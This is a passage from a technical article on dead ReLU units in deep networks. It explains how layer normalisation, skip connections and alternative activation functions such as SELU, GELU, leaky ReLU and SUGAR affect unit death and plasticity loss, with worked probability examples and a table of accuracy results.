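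They left out layer normalisation, which averages over the units of a layer for one input instead of over a batch. At width 2 it turns any two different pre-activations into 1 and −1, keeping only which is larger. In wider layers it gives better protection than batch normalisation, because the normalised values for each input average zero, so at least one unit is on for every input unless all the pre-activations are equal. RMSNorm, a common variant, only divides by the root mean square, so it changes no signs and cannot turn a layer back on.

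Layer normalisation can also give a dead unit a gradient. Suppose three units have pre-activations 4, 3 and −1. Subtracting the mean, and ignoring the rest of the normalisation, gives 2, 1 and −3. The third unit is off, but raising its pre-activation would raise the mean and lower the other two values. If the error signals at those two values are 0.6 and 0.3, the third unit receives a gradient of −(0.6 + 0.3)/3 = −0.3, and the next step raises its pre-activation. *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that optimisers such as Adam rescale even small gradients to steps of ordinary size, so these units have a good chance of turning on again. In its simplified simulation of plain gradient descent, layer normalisation reduced the number of dead units but did not prevent them. With RMSProp, which also rescales gradients, layer normalisation stopped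 the number of dead units from rising steadily.

*Plasticine* (2025), a software library for reinforcement-learning research, includes this technique and a cruder one called ReDo, which checks all units at fixed intervals and resets the inactive ones.

Fewer dead units do not always mean better learning. Researchers have often used dead units as a sign that a network is losing plasticity, its ability to keep learning when its task changes. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) found dead units only in networks with ReLU or GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and concluded that they give an incomplete picture. Its networks with layer normalisation kept their plasticity on a series of naturally shifting image tasks. In *Asymmetric Activations Keep Sinking Preactivations* (2026), networks with layer normalisation lost 10.5 points on a long series of MNIST tasks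 with shuffled pixels. Blocking the mechanisms that make pre-activations sink did not reduce the drop (10.7 points), so it must have another cause.

### Skip connections

A residual block with a dead branch still passes on its input x, unlike a dead layer in a plain network. Gradients also flow back through the skip connection, so the blocks below keep learning. The weights inside the dead branch get no gradient, but the branch's input changes as the lower blocks train, which may reactivate the branch.

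Skip connections change these odds greatly. In a plain network with 50 hidden layers of width 2 and no biases, a given input gets through every layer with probability 0.75⁵⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁷. If the same 50 layers are separate residual branches, all of them are inactive for that input with probability 0.25⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and even then the input reaches the output layer through the skip connections.

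Rister and Rubin generalise this to a rule that a network's risk of dying depends on the length of its shortest path from input to output. In U-Net, a common network for marking regions in images, the path that skips the inner layers is only two blocks of layers long. They add that skip connections do not prevent individual units from dying.

Douglas and Yu measured how often units were active in image networks trained on CIFAR-10, all with batch normalisation, skip connections or both. In two residual networks, the layers with skip connections had a higher share of active outputs throughout training than those without. In their VGG-16, which stacks convolutions without skip connections, the eighth layer had the lowest share, about 20%. Normalisation still matters in networks with skip connections. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* reports that an 18-layer ResNet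 was more sensitive to layer normalisation than shallower networks without skip connections.

### Activation functions with a slope for negative inputs

Another approach is to replace the ReLU. SELU, which levels off at a negative value instead of zero, avoided collapse in the 2018 experiments. Leaky ReLU units are never strictly dead, but a small slope may not help much. With a slope of 0.01, a gradient that passes through three layers of inactive units shrinks by a factor of a million. GELU's slope is about −0.01 at −3 and −0.000007 at −5, which may explain why researchers still find dead units in GELU networks. Rister and Rubin suspect that examples with such weak gradients are effectively dead.

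Changing only some of the units can be enough to reduce the number that die. *How Does Fourier Analysis Network Work?* (2025) reports substantially fewer dead units, averaged over 20 runs, in networks that mix ReLU and sine units in a ratio of six to two than in networks with only ReLU units.

The modified backward pass of *The Resurrection of the ReLU*, which reduced collapse in the narrow networks trained on |x|, is called SUGAR. It usually takes the slope of a smooth function called B-SiLU, which is about 0.4 at −1, where the ReLU's slope is 0. The paper also tested it on larger networks, with these test accuracies:

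| Network and data | ReLU | GELU | ReLU with B-SiLU slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 43.48% | 42.12% | 64.47% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 43.38% | 41.55% | 56.51% |
| Conv2NeXt, CIFAR-100 | 83.85% | 83.74% | 83.87% |
| Swin Transformer, Tiny-ImageNet | 61.25% | 61.39% | 57.15% |

After 40 epochs, the ordinary VGG-16 had many dead units in its last two convolutional layers, and the SUGAR version did not. But revived units probably do not explain the whole gain. Leaky ReLU's slope also lets gradients through, but ResNet-18 reached only 43.41% with it. The VGG-16 and ResNet-18 runs used no data augmentation, which leaves much room for improvement, and the paper compares SUGAR to a form of regularisation.

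### Architectures in which the start can still cause collapse

Deep, narrow ReLU networks without normalisation or skip connections remain at risk from dead units. In the 2025 tabular experiments described in the previous section, three standard initialisations failed in every run with 50 hidden layers of four units each, so the problem occurs in practice as well as in theory.

Width alone removes the risk of a dead layer, though it does not stop signals from becoming alike. Wide plain networks such as VGG-16 still lose individual units during training, and the learning rate and the number of inputs affect this at least as much as the sign symmetry of the starting weights.

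There is no sign that dead units limit accuracy in networks with both normalisation and skip connections, such as Conv2NeXt and the Swin Transformer. Replacing ReLU with GELU, which has a gradient for most negative inputs, changed the accuracy of these two networks by 0.11 and 0.14 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. Part of such a network can still fail to learn if two factors of a product both start at exactly zero, but drawing the weights from an asymmetric distribution would not fix that.
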